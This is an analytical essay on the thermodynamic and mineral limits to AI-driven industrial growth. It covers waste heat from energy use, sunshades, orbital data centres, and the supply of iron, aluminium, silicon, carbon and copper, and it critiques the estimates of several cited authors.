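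Solar panels mostly redirect energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. Whether this holds for solar power depends on what lies under the panel. For example, a panel might receive an average of 200 watts per square metre, reflect 10% of it and turn 40 watts into electricity.

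| | Bright desert | Dark ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of light the bare surface reflects | 40% | 6% |
| Heat absorbed without the panel | 120 W | 188 W |
| Heat with the panel, including its electricity | 180 W | 180 W |
| Change | +60 W | −8 W |
| Extra heat per watt of electricity | +1.5 W | −0.2 W |

The electricity counts as heat because it ends up as heat wherever people use it. On bright sand, the panel warms the planet by one and a half times its electrical output, which is half as much as a nuclear plant would add for the same electricity. On dark water, the panel makes almost no difference, though it would warm the planet very slightly if it reflected 5% instead of 10%. The desert figure is a little high because air and clouds would have kept some of the light reflected by bare sand from escaping to space.

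Panels on all the barren land outside the ice sheets would supply about 1,100 TW. If all that land were as bright as the desert in the table, the panels would add as much as 1,700 TW of heat, enough to warm the Earth by about 2.5°C with feedbacks. A reflective coating could reduce this. About a fifth of the Sun's energy arrives at wavelengths too long for silicon to use, and reflecting all of it would cut the extra heat from panels on sand from 60 watts per square metre to about 24. Panels at sea with the same coating would cool the planet.

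Solar panels over the whole surface of the Earth would yield about 20,000 TW, close to the level at which heat from reactors would start to boil the oceans. Fusion could therefore spare much land and sea, but it could not power much more industry on Earth than sunlight could.

### Murphy's argument that growth must end

The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), argues that energy use cannot keep growing for more than a few centuries. Energy use has grown by 2 to 3% a year over the past century. Murphy extends the trend from 18 TW today at 2.3% a year, which doubles energy use every 30 years and multiplies it by ten each century.

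| Milestone | When, at 2.3% a year | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 TW | 2200 | 5.8 |
| As much power as all sunlight reaching the Earth | in just over 400 years | 13.2 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | in just over 400 years | 13.8 |
| The entire output of the Sun | in 1,300 years | 44 |

At one doubling a year, the right-hand column also gives the time in years, so Murphy's four centuries become 14 years. Even that overstates the time available, because he adds a fixed 33°C for greenhouse gases and includes no feedbacks. The trend would reach the ceiling on outgoing radiation after a little over ten doublings, or about three centuries at 2.3% a year.

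Murphy also compares waste heat with today's global warming, but he uses different areas for the two. He divides waste heat by the area of the Earth's disc, which gives 0.1 watts per square metre, while the Earth's energy imbalance of roughly 1 watt per square metre is averaged over the whole surface. Averaged the same way, waste heat is about a thirtieth of the imbalance, not a tenth. The error puts the date when waste heat matches the imbalance about 60 years too early, but the corrected date still falls in the next century, as he claims.

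Better efficiency would let output grow without more heat, but probably not by much. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He expects much less than a tenfold gain in most uses. The gain is also limited in Binder's solar design, where making every material with the thermodynamic minimum of energy would cut the payback time by a factor of three. That would allow one or two extra doublings of output.

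Murphy says he is illustrating how absurd endless growth would be, not forecasting it. He expects energy growth to stop much sooner, as the population levels off and fossil fuels run down, and he doesn't count on past luck in finding minerals to continue. But a shortage of people would not stop an industrial explosion, and neither would a shortage of fossil fuels if solar panels or nuclear reactors could replace them. His arithmetic proves that growth on Earth must end, but it could end at a very high plateau. On his own trend, energy use would already have increased 55-fold before heat became unmanageable.

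He also argues that GDP would stop growing soon after energy use did. Otherwise, he says, food, energy and materials would shrink to a negligible share of spending, so anyone could buy up the supply and raise the price. This argument concerns growth in money, not in physical output.

### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu expect trouble far sooner. They predict that heat, rather than data or capital, will be the main limit on AI in the coming decades. In a sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), they estimate that the world will be 1.5°C above its pre-industrial temperature in less than 6.5 years. They say 0.3°C of that warming remains, which they multiply by a heat capacity of 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree to get 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate it would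 absorb that much heat in 6.5 years.

This calculation does not include AI. Greenhouse gases cause most of the imbalance, as Zhu and Zhu acknowledge, although they describe it as waste heat that the Earth has failed to emit. It amounts to about 690 TW, 35 times all the energy people use. Data centres draw about 0.05 TW, and Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Switching off all data centres would extend the countdown by about four hours, leaving aside the carbon dioxide from the power plants that supply them.

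The world may well pass 1.5°C of warming at about the time they give, as many climate scientists expect. But the arithmetic supports neither their claim that the global ecosystem would then collapse irreversibly nor their warning that unrestrained AI could cut the time to four or five years. By their own figures, the shorter timeline would take an extra 200 to 430 TW of heat on average over the whole period, at least ten times the world's total energy use today.

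They are more persuasive when they argue that AI could save energy. They estimate that computing the best routes for the world's roughly 40,000 large cargo ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, while poor routes waste tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They concede that cheaper production would also raise demand, which could cancel the savings. But all human waste heat equals only about 3% of the Earth's current energy imbalance, so for now such savings would help the climate almost entirely by reducing carbon dioxide.

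The oceans' heat capacity would also make warming lag behind very fast growth. If reactors supplied the growth and energy use doubled every year, then by the time it reached 2,000 TW, industry would have released only enough heat to warm the planet by about 0.2°C. The surface would warm somewhat more than that at first, because heat takes years to mix into the deep ocean, but still far less than the 3°C that this level of energy use would eventually cause. An economy growing that fast could double its energy use several more times before anyone felt the effect of the earlier doublings.

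### The "Kelvin limit"

Nachtrieb and Smith define the "Kelvin limit" as the energy use at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. They calculate that energy use would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000, or 14.4 doublings, to reach this limit. At 15% a year, that would take 67 years.

That room is smaller than it looks. The result holds only if the starting temperature is 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space. Starting from the actual surface temperature of 288 K removes one doubling, and the ceiling on outgoing radiation removes about three more. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) makes the simpler point that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100°C, so 67 years is an upper bound on how long growth could continue at that rate.

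The growth rate is the weakest part of Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate. Electricity demand from AI has grown by about 15% a year, and they apply that rate to all the energy the world uses. But they report that AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. At 15% a year, AI would take about 40 years to match today's total energy use, which would put the boiling point more than a century away. Their assumption suits an industrial explosion better, because all energy use would grow together, and much faster than 15% a year. If energy use doubled every year, the roughly ten doublings that remain after accounting for feedbacks would take about a decade.

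Their simulation leaves out the heat limit. Energy use keeps growing until fusion consumes the last deuterium in about 2200. If demand were still growing by 15% a year then, fusion would be releasing more than two trillion exajoules a year, and the Earth would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses waste heat to argue against rapid progress in AI. It rightly concludes that 100 million AI systems drawing a gigawatt each, or 100,000 TW in total, would overheat the planet. The argument depends on each system needing a gigawatt. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a modern AI chip on about 1,000. If each system needed one such chip, 100 million of them would use 0.1 TW, and their heat would hardly affect the Earth's temperature.

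### Sunshades and reflective surfaces

A society could also keep cool by absorbing less sunlight. The Roots of Progress, a blog about technology and progress, notes that the Earth's energy imbalance is tiny compared with the flows in and out, so a small change to either flow could correct it. That is true today, and waste heat of 2,000 TW would still be only 1.7% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, but at ten doublings waste heat would be 17%.

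A sunshade would have to block that 1.7% to cancel the heat of a hundredfold expansion. The usual proposal places it at least 1.5 million km from the Earth, towards the Sun, where it could keep pace with the Earth. It would need to cover three or four million km², about the area of India. At 4 grams per square metre, roughly a tenth the weight of kitchen foil, it would weigh 12 to 16 million tonnes. Nobody could launch that now, but it is a modest amount of material for an economy a hundred times larger than today's.

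Each further doubling of waste heat would need twice as much shade. At twelve doublings, the shade would have to block two thirds of sunlight, and beyond 12.6 doublings even a completely dark Earth would be warmer than it is now. Farms and solar panels would have failed well before that. A shade also dims the day, mostly in the tropics, while industry gives off heat day and night wherever it is located, so some regions would warm and others cool even if the average temperature stayed the same. The shade would have to last as long as the industry did, because if the shade failed, most of the warming it had held back would arrive within decades.

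Mirrors or white surfaces on the ground are a poor substitute. Making dark land reflect 40 percentage points more light sends back at most 80 watts per square metre, so cancelling 2,000 TW would take at least 25 million km². That is nearly as much as all the barren land outside the ice sheets, and much of that land is already too bright to gain 40 points. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere take far less material. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide there and cooled the world by about half a degree. But the particles fall out within a year or two, and larger amounts clump into larger drops that reflect less light per tonne.

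Removing carbon dioxide would help the Earth shed heat instead of blocking sunlight. Each halving of its concentration lets about 4 more watts per square metre escape, enough to offset the waste heat from a hundredfold expansion. This works roughly once, because halving today's concentration would already take it below the pre-industrial level, and crops grow poorly when it falls much further.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* mentions "planetary air conditioning" that beams waste heat into space, and treats it as a remote prospect. Physics supports this scepticism. Pumping heat from 15°C to a radiator at 300°C takes about one joule of work for every joule of heat, even with a perfect machine, and the radiator then has to emit both the heat and the work.

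### Moving industry off the planet

Heat that industry gives off in space does not warm the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith expect data centres to move into orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. Smith works for Blue Origin, which builds rockets, so he has a stake in the idea. In their first paper, Zhu and Zhu describe orbit as a place to keep computing's heat away from the biosphere, though this would require radiators several square kilometres in size. But in the sequel they say that poor cooling and costly launches rule out meaningful scale.

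Cooling data centres in orbit looks manageable. A thin radiator at 300 K sheds about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need a little over one square kilometre of radiator. The solar panels to run it would cover about three square kilometres. Launching the equipment also releases heat on Earth, which Zhu and Zhu call a "heat debt". A rocket burns several hundred megajoules of fuel for every kilogram it puts into orbit. Equipment that draws 100 watts per kilogram would give off that much heat in a month or two on the ground, so moving it to orbit soon reduces the total heat released on Earth.

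Moving heavy industry into orbit helps less if its products come back down. A kilogram returning from low orbit releases about 30 megajoules as it slows in the atmosphere, which is more than it takes to make a kilogram of steel on the ground. A steelworks in orbit could supply other factories in space without warming the Earth, but it would be a bad way to supply cities on the ground. Computing is much better suited to the move because its results can be sent down by radio.

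## Iron, aluminium, silicon and carbon

Solar panels on all the world's land would allow about eight doublings of energy use, and the limit from waste heat is about ten. An economy that large would also need materials. MacAskill and Moorhouse list iron, aluminium, silicon and carbon among the elements that industry has barely begun to use, along with copper, which is far scarcer.

Iron is the cheapest and most widely used metal, according to *Iron and Steel* (Tuck, 2026). Nearly all of it becomes steel. In the United States, construction takes 31% of steel shipments and carmaking takes 15%. Aluminium is lighter and conducts electricity well. According to *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026), transport accounts for 36% of American aluminium use, packaging for 24%, building for 13% and electrical equipment for 9%.

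Most refined silicon goes into steel, cast iron, aluminium alloys and silicones, and a much purer grade goes into computer chips and solar panels. Concrete, glass and brick also contain silicon, but their makers use it in its natural form, bound to oxygen. People use carbon mostly as fuel, but industry also needs it for plastics, electrodes and the coke that turns iron ore into iron.

| Element | Share of continental crust | Yearly production (tonnes) | Reserves (tonnes) | Resources (tonnes) |
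|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 5.4% | 1.6 billion | 87 billion | over 260 billion |
| Aluminium | 8.1% | 74 million | about 7 billion | 14–19 billion |
| Silicon | 28.2% | 9.6 million | no estimate | "abundant" |
| Carbon | 0.02–0.2% | about 10 billion | about 1,000 billion | at least 7,500 billion |

The crustal shares of iron, aluminium and silicon come from Railsback's *Abundance and form of the most abundant elements in Earth's continental crust*. Estimates of carbon's share vary about tenfold. The 2025 production figures for iron, aluminium and silicon, and their reserves and resources, come from the yearly summaries of the US Geological Survey (USGS). The carbon figures come from energy statistics and cover only coal, oil and gas.

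The aluminium row needs converting because miners report bauxite, the ore, and roughly four tonnes of bauxite yield one of aluminium. Merrill (2026), in *Bauxite and Alumina*, gives bauxite reserves of 29 billion tonnes and resources of 55 to 75 billion. Silicon comes from quartz and similar rock. Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, gives no total for these, but judges that most producing countries have enough for many decades.

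People have mined very roughly 50 billion tonnes of iron so far. That is equal to more than half of what remains in reserves and almost a fifth of what remains in resources. It is a tiny fraction, about two millionths, only when compared with all the iron in the top kilometre of the continents.

### How many doublings of iron

According to Tuck (2026), in *Iron Ore*, mines produced 2.6 billion tonnes of usable ore in 2025, containing 1.6 billion tonnes of iron. If that rate doubles every year, the stock formula gives, for reserves,

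*n* = log₂(1 + (87 × 0.693) / (1.6 × 1)) = log₂(38.7) = 5.3.

Resources of 260 billion tonnes allow log₂(113.6), or 6.8, doublings. Tuck's figure is a minimum, but a true figure twice as high would add only one doubling.

Ordinary rock contains far more iron than ore deposits do. Land covers 149 million km², so its top kilometre contains 149 million km³ of rock, which weighs about 4 × 10¹⁷ tonnes at 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre. If 5.4% of that is iron, there are 2.2 × 10¹⁶ tonnes of it, enough to last through 23 doublings. The same calculation for the other elements gives the following results.

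| Element | Doublings to exhaust reserves | Resources | Top kilometre of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 5.3 | 6.8 | 23 |
| Aluminium | 6.1 | 7.0–7.5 | 28 |
| Silicon | – | – | 33 |
| Carbon, including fuel | 6.1 | 9.0 | 12–16 |
| Carbon, materials only | 10.4 | 13.3 | 17–20 |

The right-hand column is not a forecast. Rock near the surface is about 4% iron, somewhat less than the crust as a whole, but correcting for that removes less than half a doubling. A larger problem is that the last doubling always takes half the total, so in the final year miners would have to strip 500 metres of rock from every continent, including the land under cities, farms and solar panels.

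The iron is also in a form that is hard to extract. The crust consists almost entirely of oxygen compounds, especially silicates (Mason and Moore, 1982). Crude ore in today's reserves averages about 44% iron, so 2.3 tonnes of it contain a tonne of the metal. Getting the same amount from ordinary rock would require 25 tonnes, and much of that iron is locked inside silicate crystals, so a magnet cannot separate it.

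### What it takes to free a metal from oxygen

Iron, aluminium, silicon and carbon are usually bound to oxygen in nature, apart from the carbon in fossil fuels and living things. The Gibbs free energy of a reaction is the maximum useful work it could do, and reversing the reaction takes at least that much work, whatever the method. When iron combines with oxygen to form iron oxide (Fe₂O₃), that maximum is 742 kilojoules for every 112 grams of iron, so turning the oxide back into metal takes at least 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron.

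| Element | Starting compound | Minimum energy (MJ per kg of element) |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | Iron oxide | 6.6 |
| Aluminium | Alumina | 29 |
| Silicon | Silica | 30 |
| Carbon | Carbon dioxide | 33 |

The best ironworks and aluminium smelters already use at most about twice these minimums, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Better technology could therefore at most roughly double the iron or aluminium produced with the same energy.

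Judging by prices, the ore itself matters little. Going by Merrill's figures for 2024, the four tonnes of imported bauxite needed to make a tonne of aluminium cost about $124 in the United States, some 4% of the metal's price of about $2,850. The rest paid for refining, smelting, equipment, labour, transport and profit. A smelter uses roughly 50 MJ of electricity per kilogram of aluminium, so companies build smelters near cheap power and ship the ore to them. When Middle Eastern smelters fell short in early 2026, companies elsewhere looked at restarting idle plants. S&P Global's *Aluminum smelter restarts to offset Middle East shortfalls* reported that high gas prices threatened production in Europe.

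If robots did the work and built the equipment, there would be no labour cost, and much of the remaining cost would be energy. Energy also gives a more realistic ceiling for iron than the 23 doublings above. At twice the minimum energy, today's production takes about 0.7 TW, or 3% of the world's primary energy. If that share stayed the same while energy use grew to the 6,000 TW that panels on all land could supply, iron output would stop growing after 8.2 doublings. Miners would by then have extracted about 680 billion tonnes of iron, which is 2.6 times the known resources but only 0.003% of the iron in the top kilometre.

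Even if ironmaking used all 6,000 TW, iron output could double only 13 times. After 23 doublings, freeing the iron from its oxide would take at least 3 million TW, or 18 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So the top kilometre contains far more iron than any economy on Earth could smelt. Whether iron limits the plateau depends on how hard it would be to find or extract the few hundred billion tonnes beyond known resources.

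### Clay, taconite and ordinary rock

Low-grade iron ore is already mined commercially. American iron resources are mostly taconite, a hard rock that is about a quarter iron. Mills grind it to powder, separate out the iron minerals and bake the concentrate into pellets. Eight mines with such plants ship 98% of the country's usable ore. World resources average 29% iron, so moving from reserves to resources would make most of the world's mines more like the taconite mines in Minnesota.

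Clay is the main alternative to bauxite as a source of aluminium. Merrill notes that American refineries make alumina commercially only from bauxite, but says clay would also work and exists in vast quantities. He lists anorthosite, an aluminium-rich rock, as another possible source. He calls the non-bauxite aluminium in most major producing countries "essentially inexhaustible", though currently too expensive to extract.

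Breaking the oxygen bonds takes 29 MJ per kilogram of aluminium, whatever the rock. Separating alumina from the silica in clay should add less than 1 MJ in theory, but real plants would use much more because they would have to dissolve the clay in acid, purify the solution and recover the acid. Refining bauxite into alumina now takes very roughly 20 MJ per kilogram of aluminium eventually produced. If clay took three times as much, which is an assumption, the energy for the whole process would rise from about 70 MJ to 110 MJ. For a given energy supply, that would lower the limit on aluminium output by about two thirds of a doubling.

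Extracting iron from ordinary rock could carry a larger energy penalty. Each tonne of iron would require digging up and finely grinding 25 tonnes of rock, which takes around 2.5 GJ, or 2.5 MJ per kilogram of iron. That penalty would be modest if grinding freed the iron minerals. Where the iron is locked inside silicates, though, a plant would have to dissolve or melt the rock, and melting the 25 kilograms needed for each kilogram of iron takes about 40 MJ. Iron would then need about four times as much energy as it does now, which would mean two fewer doublings of output. The penalty would be smaller if the same plant also extracted the aluminium and silicon, or recovered heat from the molten waste.

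Industry would probably not need to go that far. There are many grades of ore between taconite and average rock that nobody has had a reason to survey, and an extra 420 billion tonnes is small compared with what the crust contains. How quickly poorer ores would slow a growing economy is a separate question, covered later with the model of an automated economy.

### Carbon as fuel and as material

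Most carbon leaves the ground as fuel and enters the air as carbon dioxide. If extraction starts at today's rate and doubles every year, the known reserves of coal, oil and gas last about six doublings and resources about nine. If solar power replaced the fuel, industry would still use roughly half a billion tonnes of fossil carbon a year for plastics and other chemicals. Counting only that use adds more than four doublings to both figures.

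The carbon in fuel can be recovered after it is burned. The air contains about 900 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly as much as fossil reserves do, and the oceans contain some forty times more. Separating carbon dioxide from air takes at least 2 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and present-day capture plants use at least ten times that. Removing the oxygen takes another 33 MJ. The recovered carbon would be a poor source of energy, since burning it again returns at most 33 MJ, but an economy with plenty of solar power could use it to make plastic. Limestone holds even more carbon than the oceans, and heating it releases concentrated carbon dioxide.

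Ironmaking is a more awkward use of carbon. Blast furnaces burn coke for heat and to remove oxygen from the ore. Making a tonne of steel from scrap instead of ore saves 0.6 tonnes of coking coal (Tuck, 2026, *Iron and Steel Scrap*). At that rate, smelting all 260 billion tonnes of iron in known resources would take about 160 billion tonnes of coal. The ground holds that much coal, but only some of it makes good coke. Burning 160 billion tonnes would emit about 450 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in less than seven years, equal to twelve years of fossil fuel emissions at today's rate.

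To limit its effect on the climate, an industrial explosion would have to make iron without coke. Either hydrogen or an electric current can remove the oxygen from the ore, and hydrogen leaves water as the by-product. Plants that reduce ore without melting it made about 95 million tonnes of iron in the first nine months of 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *Global recycled steel use hits 630 million mt, Turkey still top importer* (2026). Nearly all of these plants run on natural gas or coal, but the same kind of furnace can run on hydrogen, and small plants have done so.

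### Pure silicon

Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the crust, but it must be purified before a chip factory can use it. Furnaces heat quartz with carbon to produce silicon metal that is about 99% pure. To make polysilicon, the grade for solar cells and chips, a refinery turns this metal into a gas or volatile liquid, distils it repeatedly and deposits the silicon again on hot rods. Solar cells can tolerate at most about one impurity atom in a million, and chips far fewer. Most manufacturers then melt the polysilicon and slowly pull a single crystal from it.

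All this takes far more energy than the chemistry requires. Freeing silicon from quartz takes a minimum of 30 MJ per kilogram, but polysilicon refineries use around 200 MJ per kilogram, on top of the energy used to make the silicon metal. A square metre of solar panel needs about 0.45 kilograms of polysilicon, including the silicon lost in sawing, so the refining uses about 90 MJ. At an average of 40 watts, the panel generates that much in 26 days.

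Purity also depends on skill. Schnebele reports that an American plant stopped making polysilicon at the end of 2024 because it could not meet its customer's requirements for quality and volume. There was no worldwide shortage, though. Oversupply, weak demand and existing stocks of polysilicon pushed down the price of silicon metal in 2025, and China made almost 80% of the world's silicon materials.

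In an industrial explosion, the limit on silicon supply would be how fast refineries and crystal-growing furnaces could be built. Generating 2,000 TW with silicon panels would take about 22 billion tonnes of purified silicon, and the world now makes under 2 million tonnes a year. Annual output would have to double about 13 times to match that amount. Solar power would have to double nearly as many times, since panels now provide about 0.3 TW, so refineries could keep pace by growing about as fast as the solar industry.

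Chips are harder to scale up than solar cells. In the one-year solar system with plastic panels, the factory for silicon power switches has a breakeven time of 151 days, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell. Such delays could slow growth considerably, but they don't lower the plateau, because more refineries can always purify more quartz.

### Why recycling cannot supply growth

Steel still contains its iron after use, so it can be recycled. Tuck puts American recycling rates at nearly 100% for cars, 97% for structural steel, 78% for appliances, 62% for steel containers and 46% for small and mixed goods. Some metal rusts away or ends up in landfill. Copper from motors and wiring also contaminates scrap steel and is hard to remove, so steelmakers often dilute the scrap with new iron.

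Steel mills worldwide use about 630 million tonnes of scrap a year, according to SteelOrbis. EUWID's *Scrap use in global steel production rises in 2025* puts total steel production at 1.85 billion tonnes, so scrap supplies about a third of the metal. Better collection would raise that share, but scrap could not supply all of today's production. If steel lasts 40 years on average, the products now wearing out date from around 1985, when the world made 719 million tonnes, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). Recovering all of it would cover only 39% of today's production.

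Faster growth makes the gap much wider. If products last *L* years, output doubles every *d* years, and recyclers recover a fraction *r* of each old product, then worn-out goods can supply

share from old scrap = *r* × 2^(−*L*/*d*).

With 90% recovery, this gives the following shares.

| Doubling time of output | Products last 40 years | 10 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 36% | 71% | 88% |
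| 10 years | 6% | 45% | 84% |
| 1 year | almost nothing | 0.1% | 45% |

An economy that doubles every year would have to mine nearly all the metal for its long-lived buildings and machines. Recycling would matter only for things that wear out quickly, such as solar panels that last one year. Scrapping goods early would release their metal sooner but would also reduce the stock of machines, which needs to grow.

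Mining would continue after growth stopped. After 8.2 doublings, the world would be producing about 470 billion tonnes of iron a year. If output stayed there and products lasted 20 years, the iron in use would grow to 9,400 billion tonnes, fourteen times what miners had extracted by the end of growth. The amount wearing out each year would then match the amount industry used. Even if recycling recovered 90% of it, mines would have to replace the remaining 47 billion tonnes a year, about 30 times what they produce today. Known resources would have run out long before, but the top kilometre of land could replace these losses for more than 400,000 years if industry had learned to use such poor rock.

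The mature economy would need less energy per kilogram of metal. Melting a kilogram of scrap steel takes at least 1.4 MJ, about a fifth of the minimum for making iron from ore. For aluminium, that fraction is about 4%. With nine tenths of its iron coming from scrap, the economy could in principle make about three times as much steel with the same energy as it did while growing.

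## Copper and the scarcer elements

Copper makes up about 0.006% of the continental crust, nearly a thousand times less than iron. USGS's *Tin Statistics and Information* gives 63 parts per million for copper, 94 for zinc, 12 for lead and 2 for tin. Industry can afford these metals only because geological processes have concentrated small amounts of them into ore. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025), a study for Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, gives an average of 0.58% copper for copper ore. That is about 90 times the concentration in ordinary rock, while the ratio for iron ore is only about eight.

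Since mills lose some of the copper, producing a tonne of the metal takes roughly 200 tonnes of ore, compared with a little over two for iron. In an open pit, miners may also have to clear away two or three tonnes of waste rock to reach each tonne of ore.

Copper is chemically easier to extract than iron. Most copper ore contains copper bound to sulfur, and burning off the sulfur releases more energy than it takes to free the metal. Most of the energy goes into handling rock. For a typical open-pit ore with 0.7% copper, Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, estimates that each kilogram of metal takes about 29 megajoules (MJ) for digging, 48 MJ for crushing and separating the ore, and 47 MJ for smelting and refining. If the ore contained half as much copper, digging, crushing and separating would take twice as much energy per kilogram of metal, while smelting and refining would take the same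 amount. Philibert and Arndt likewise put crushing and grinding at 37% of the energy used in mining, and they are the largest reason why poorer ore takes more energy.

### How many doublings of copper

In *Copper*, Flanagan (2026) puts world mine production in 2025 at 23 million tonnes, reserves at 980 million, identified resources at 1.5 billion and undiscovered resources at about 3.5 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 2.1 billion tonnes for discovered copper includes 600 million already mined, so the amount left in known and suspected deposits is 5.0 billion tonnes, not 5.6 billion. The stock formula gives these results.

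| What counts as supply | Copper (billion tonnes) | Doublings left if mining doubles every year | Doublings left if it doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 0.98 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Identified resources | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Identified and undiscovered resources | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Estimated deposits down to 3.3 km | 89 | 11.4 | 8.1 |
| All copper in the top kilometre of land | 25,000 | 19.5 | 16.2 |

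If copper output doubled every year, known and suspected deposits would be just enough for it to grow a hundredfold. That growth would use up 3.3 billion tonnes. Mines would then be producing 2.3 billion tonnes a year, which would exhaust the remaining 1.7 billion in about nine months.

Recycling could not yet replace mining, because most of the copper would be in new equipment. Around 500 million tonnes of copper are in use today, so an economy a hundred times larger and wired the same way would eventually contain about 50 billion tonnes. The deposits in the third row could therefore supply a hundred times today's output briefly, but could not sustain it.

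The 89 billion tonnes in the fourth row would be enough. Philibert and Arndt take this estimate from Kesler and Wilkinson, who assumed that mines could go down to 3.3 km. Philibert and Arndt doubt that anyone will ever find most of this copper. Common geophysical methods work reliably only to a few hundred metres, and methods that reach several kilometres lose resolution with depth. Olympic Dam in Australia, a rare example of a large deposit with no part near the surface, lies under 300 metres of other rock, and geologists found it largely by accident. Deep mines are also hot, dangerous and expensive. Kidd Creek in Canada, the deepest mine for ordinary metals, reaches almost 3,000 metres, and its owner shelved a plan to go deeper.

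Robots would weaken these objections. They could work in heat that would kill a miner, and they could search by drilling instead of guessing from the surface. Drilling one hole 3.3 km deep in every square kilometre of land would total about 490 million kilometres. At 500 MJ per metre, which is probably an overestimate, this would take about 40% of the energy the world now uses in a year. That is impractical today, but would be practical for an economy a hundred times larger. The holes would find only deposits about a kilometre wide or more, and many of these would be under cities or protected land, so 89 billion tonnes is best treated as an upper limit on what mines could supply.

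Mining on that scale would also leave enormous amounts of waste. At today's grades, producing 2.3 billion tonnes of copper a year would require crushing more than 460 billion tonnes of ore, over four times the weight of all the ores, gravel, fuels, crops and timber that people extracted in 2024. Crushing and separating the ore would take only a few terawatts, but the leftover powder, called tailings, would have to be stored. Copper mining already produces about a third of the world's tailings, and the sulfur in them can turn rainwater acidic.

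### The mineralogical barrier

The last row of the table assumes that industry could extract copper from ordinary rock. Brian Skinner, a geologist at Yale, argued that this would cause a sudden jump in cost, which he called the "mineralogical barrier". Copper does not form its own minerals in ordinary rock. Its atoms are scattered through common minerals, where they replace atoms of more abundant metals.

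One element can readily replace another in a crystal if their charged atoms have a similar charge and differ by less than about 15% in radius. Lead, for example, can replace potassium in mica and feldspar, and some rocks contain 20 times the average amount of lead without a single grain of lead mineral. As a rough rule, an element begins to form separate minerals when it makes up about 0.1% of the rock. Heinrich and Candela agree that common minerals normally hold most of the scarce elements, and that industry needs the unusual rocks in which these elements form their own minerals.

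The difference matters because a mill can separate grains but not atoms. With ordinary ore, it grinds the rock and floats off the copper mineral, producing a concentrate of 20 to 30% copper. Nearly all the rock is discarded before the furnace. If the copper is inside mica, finer grinding does not help. A plant would have to break down the mica itself to extract a few atoms in every thousand.

Nobody had done this for copper, so Skinner used figures from research on making alumina from clay. He assumed that the copper was in biotite, a dark mica that made up a third of the rock, that a mill could collect all the biotite, and that treating it would take as much energy per tonne as treating clay. His results, in megajoules per kilogram of copper, are roughly as follows.

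| Copper in the rock | In a separate sulfide mineral | Inside mica |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 120 | 850 |
| 0.1% | 580 | 5,700 |
| 0.01% | 5,400 | 56,000 |

Freeing copper from mica takes seven to ten times as much energy as freeing it from sulfide ore of the same grade. The actual increase would be larger, because sulfide ore runs out at about 0.1% copper and large bodies of ordinary rock contain less than that. At the crustal average of 63 parts per million, Skinner's method gives an energy requirement of about 89,000 MJ per kilogram of copper. Producing copper at today's rate would then take 65 TW, more than three times humanity's current energy use.

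Even if an economy with solar panels on all the world's land used a tenth of its 6,000 TW to extract copper from ordinary rock, it could produce only about nine times as much as mines do today, or just over three doublings. Reserves alone allow almost five. The economy therefore could not reach the 19.5 doublings that the copper in the top kilometre would allow unless someone found a far better method of extraction.

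This changes the meaning of MacAskill and Moorhouse's reassurance about the crust. Their hundredfold solar expansion would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, about 0.0015% of what the continental crust contains. But Skinner estimates that only 0.001 to 0.01% of a scarce metal is in ore minerals, which for copper is 14 to 140 billion tonnes. The expansion could therefore need anything from a seventh of the crust's copper in ore minerals to more than all of it. The deep-deposit estimate of 89 billion tonnes falls within Skinner's range, although he expected deposits to become rarer below the top few kilometres.

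### How strong is the evidence for the barrier?

The geological case for the barrier is strong, but its height is a guess. Skinner called his estimate optimistic because it ignores waste rock and assumes that no copper is lost. It could instead be too pessimistic, because a copper plant would handle much less product from each tonne of rock than a clay refinery, which has to purify and bake a large amount of alumina. Breaking down biotite would also release iron, magnesium and aluminium, so the energy used could be divided among several metals. If a better process cut the energy tenfold, ordinary rock could supply 3.3 more doublings, bringing the total to between six and seven.

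The history of mining shows that copper ore grades can fall a long way without raising the energy used per tonne of metal. In 1930 the average ore contained 1.7% copper, and producing a tonne of metal took about 70 gigajoules (GJ). Philibert and Arndt report that the energy fell to 53 GJ in 1970, when ore averaged 1.3%, and was back up to 69 GJ in 2010, when it averaged 0.7%. Open pits and better equipment had offset the need to process more than twice as much rock per tonne of copper.

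*Ore grade metal production and energy*, an older USGS paper, suggested that industry would not mine ore below about 0.20 to 0.25% copper for common uses. The Aitik mine in Sweden now works ore at 0.25%, the upper end of that range, and Philibert and Arndt count it among the best performers. Its success suggests that the cutoff is too strict but has not yet disproved it.

Estimates of the total have also grown. In 1970, geologists thought that identified and undiscovered resources together contained 1.6 billion tonnes of copper, according to USGS's *Appendixes* (2026). After half a century of mining, the estimate for what remains is three times as large. Reserves tripled between 1995 and 2023 while annual production more than doubled. The inflation-adjusted price of copper also roughly doubled, which made some low-grade rock profitable to mine.

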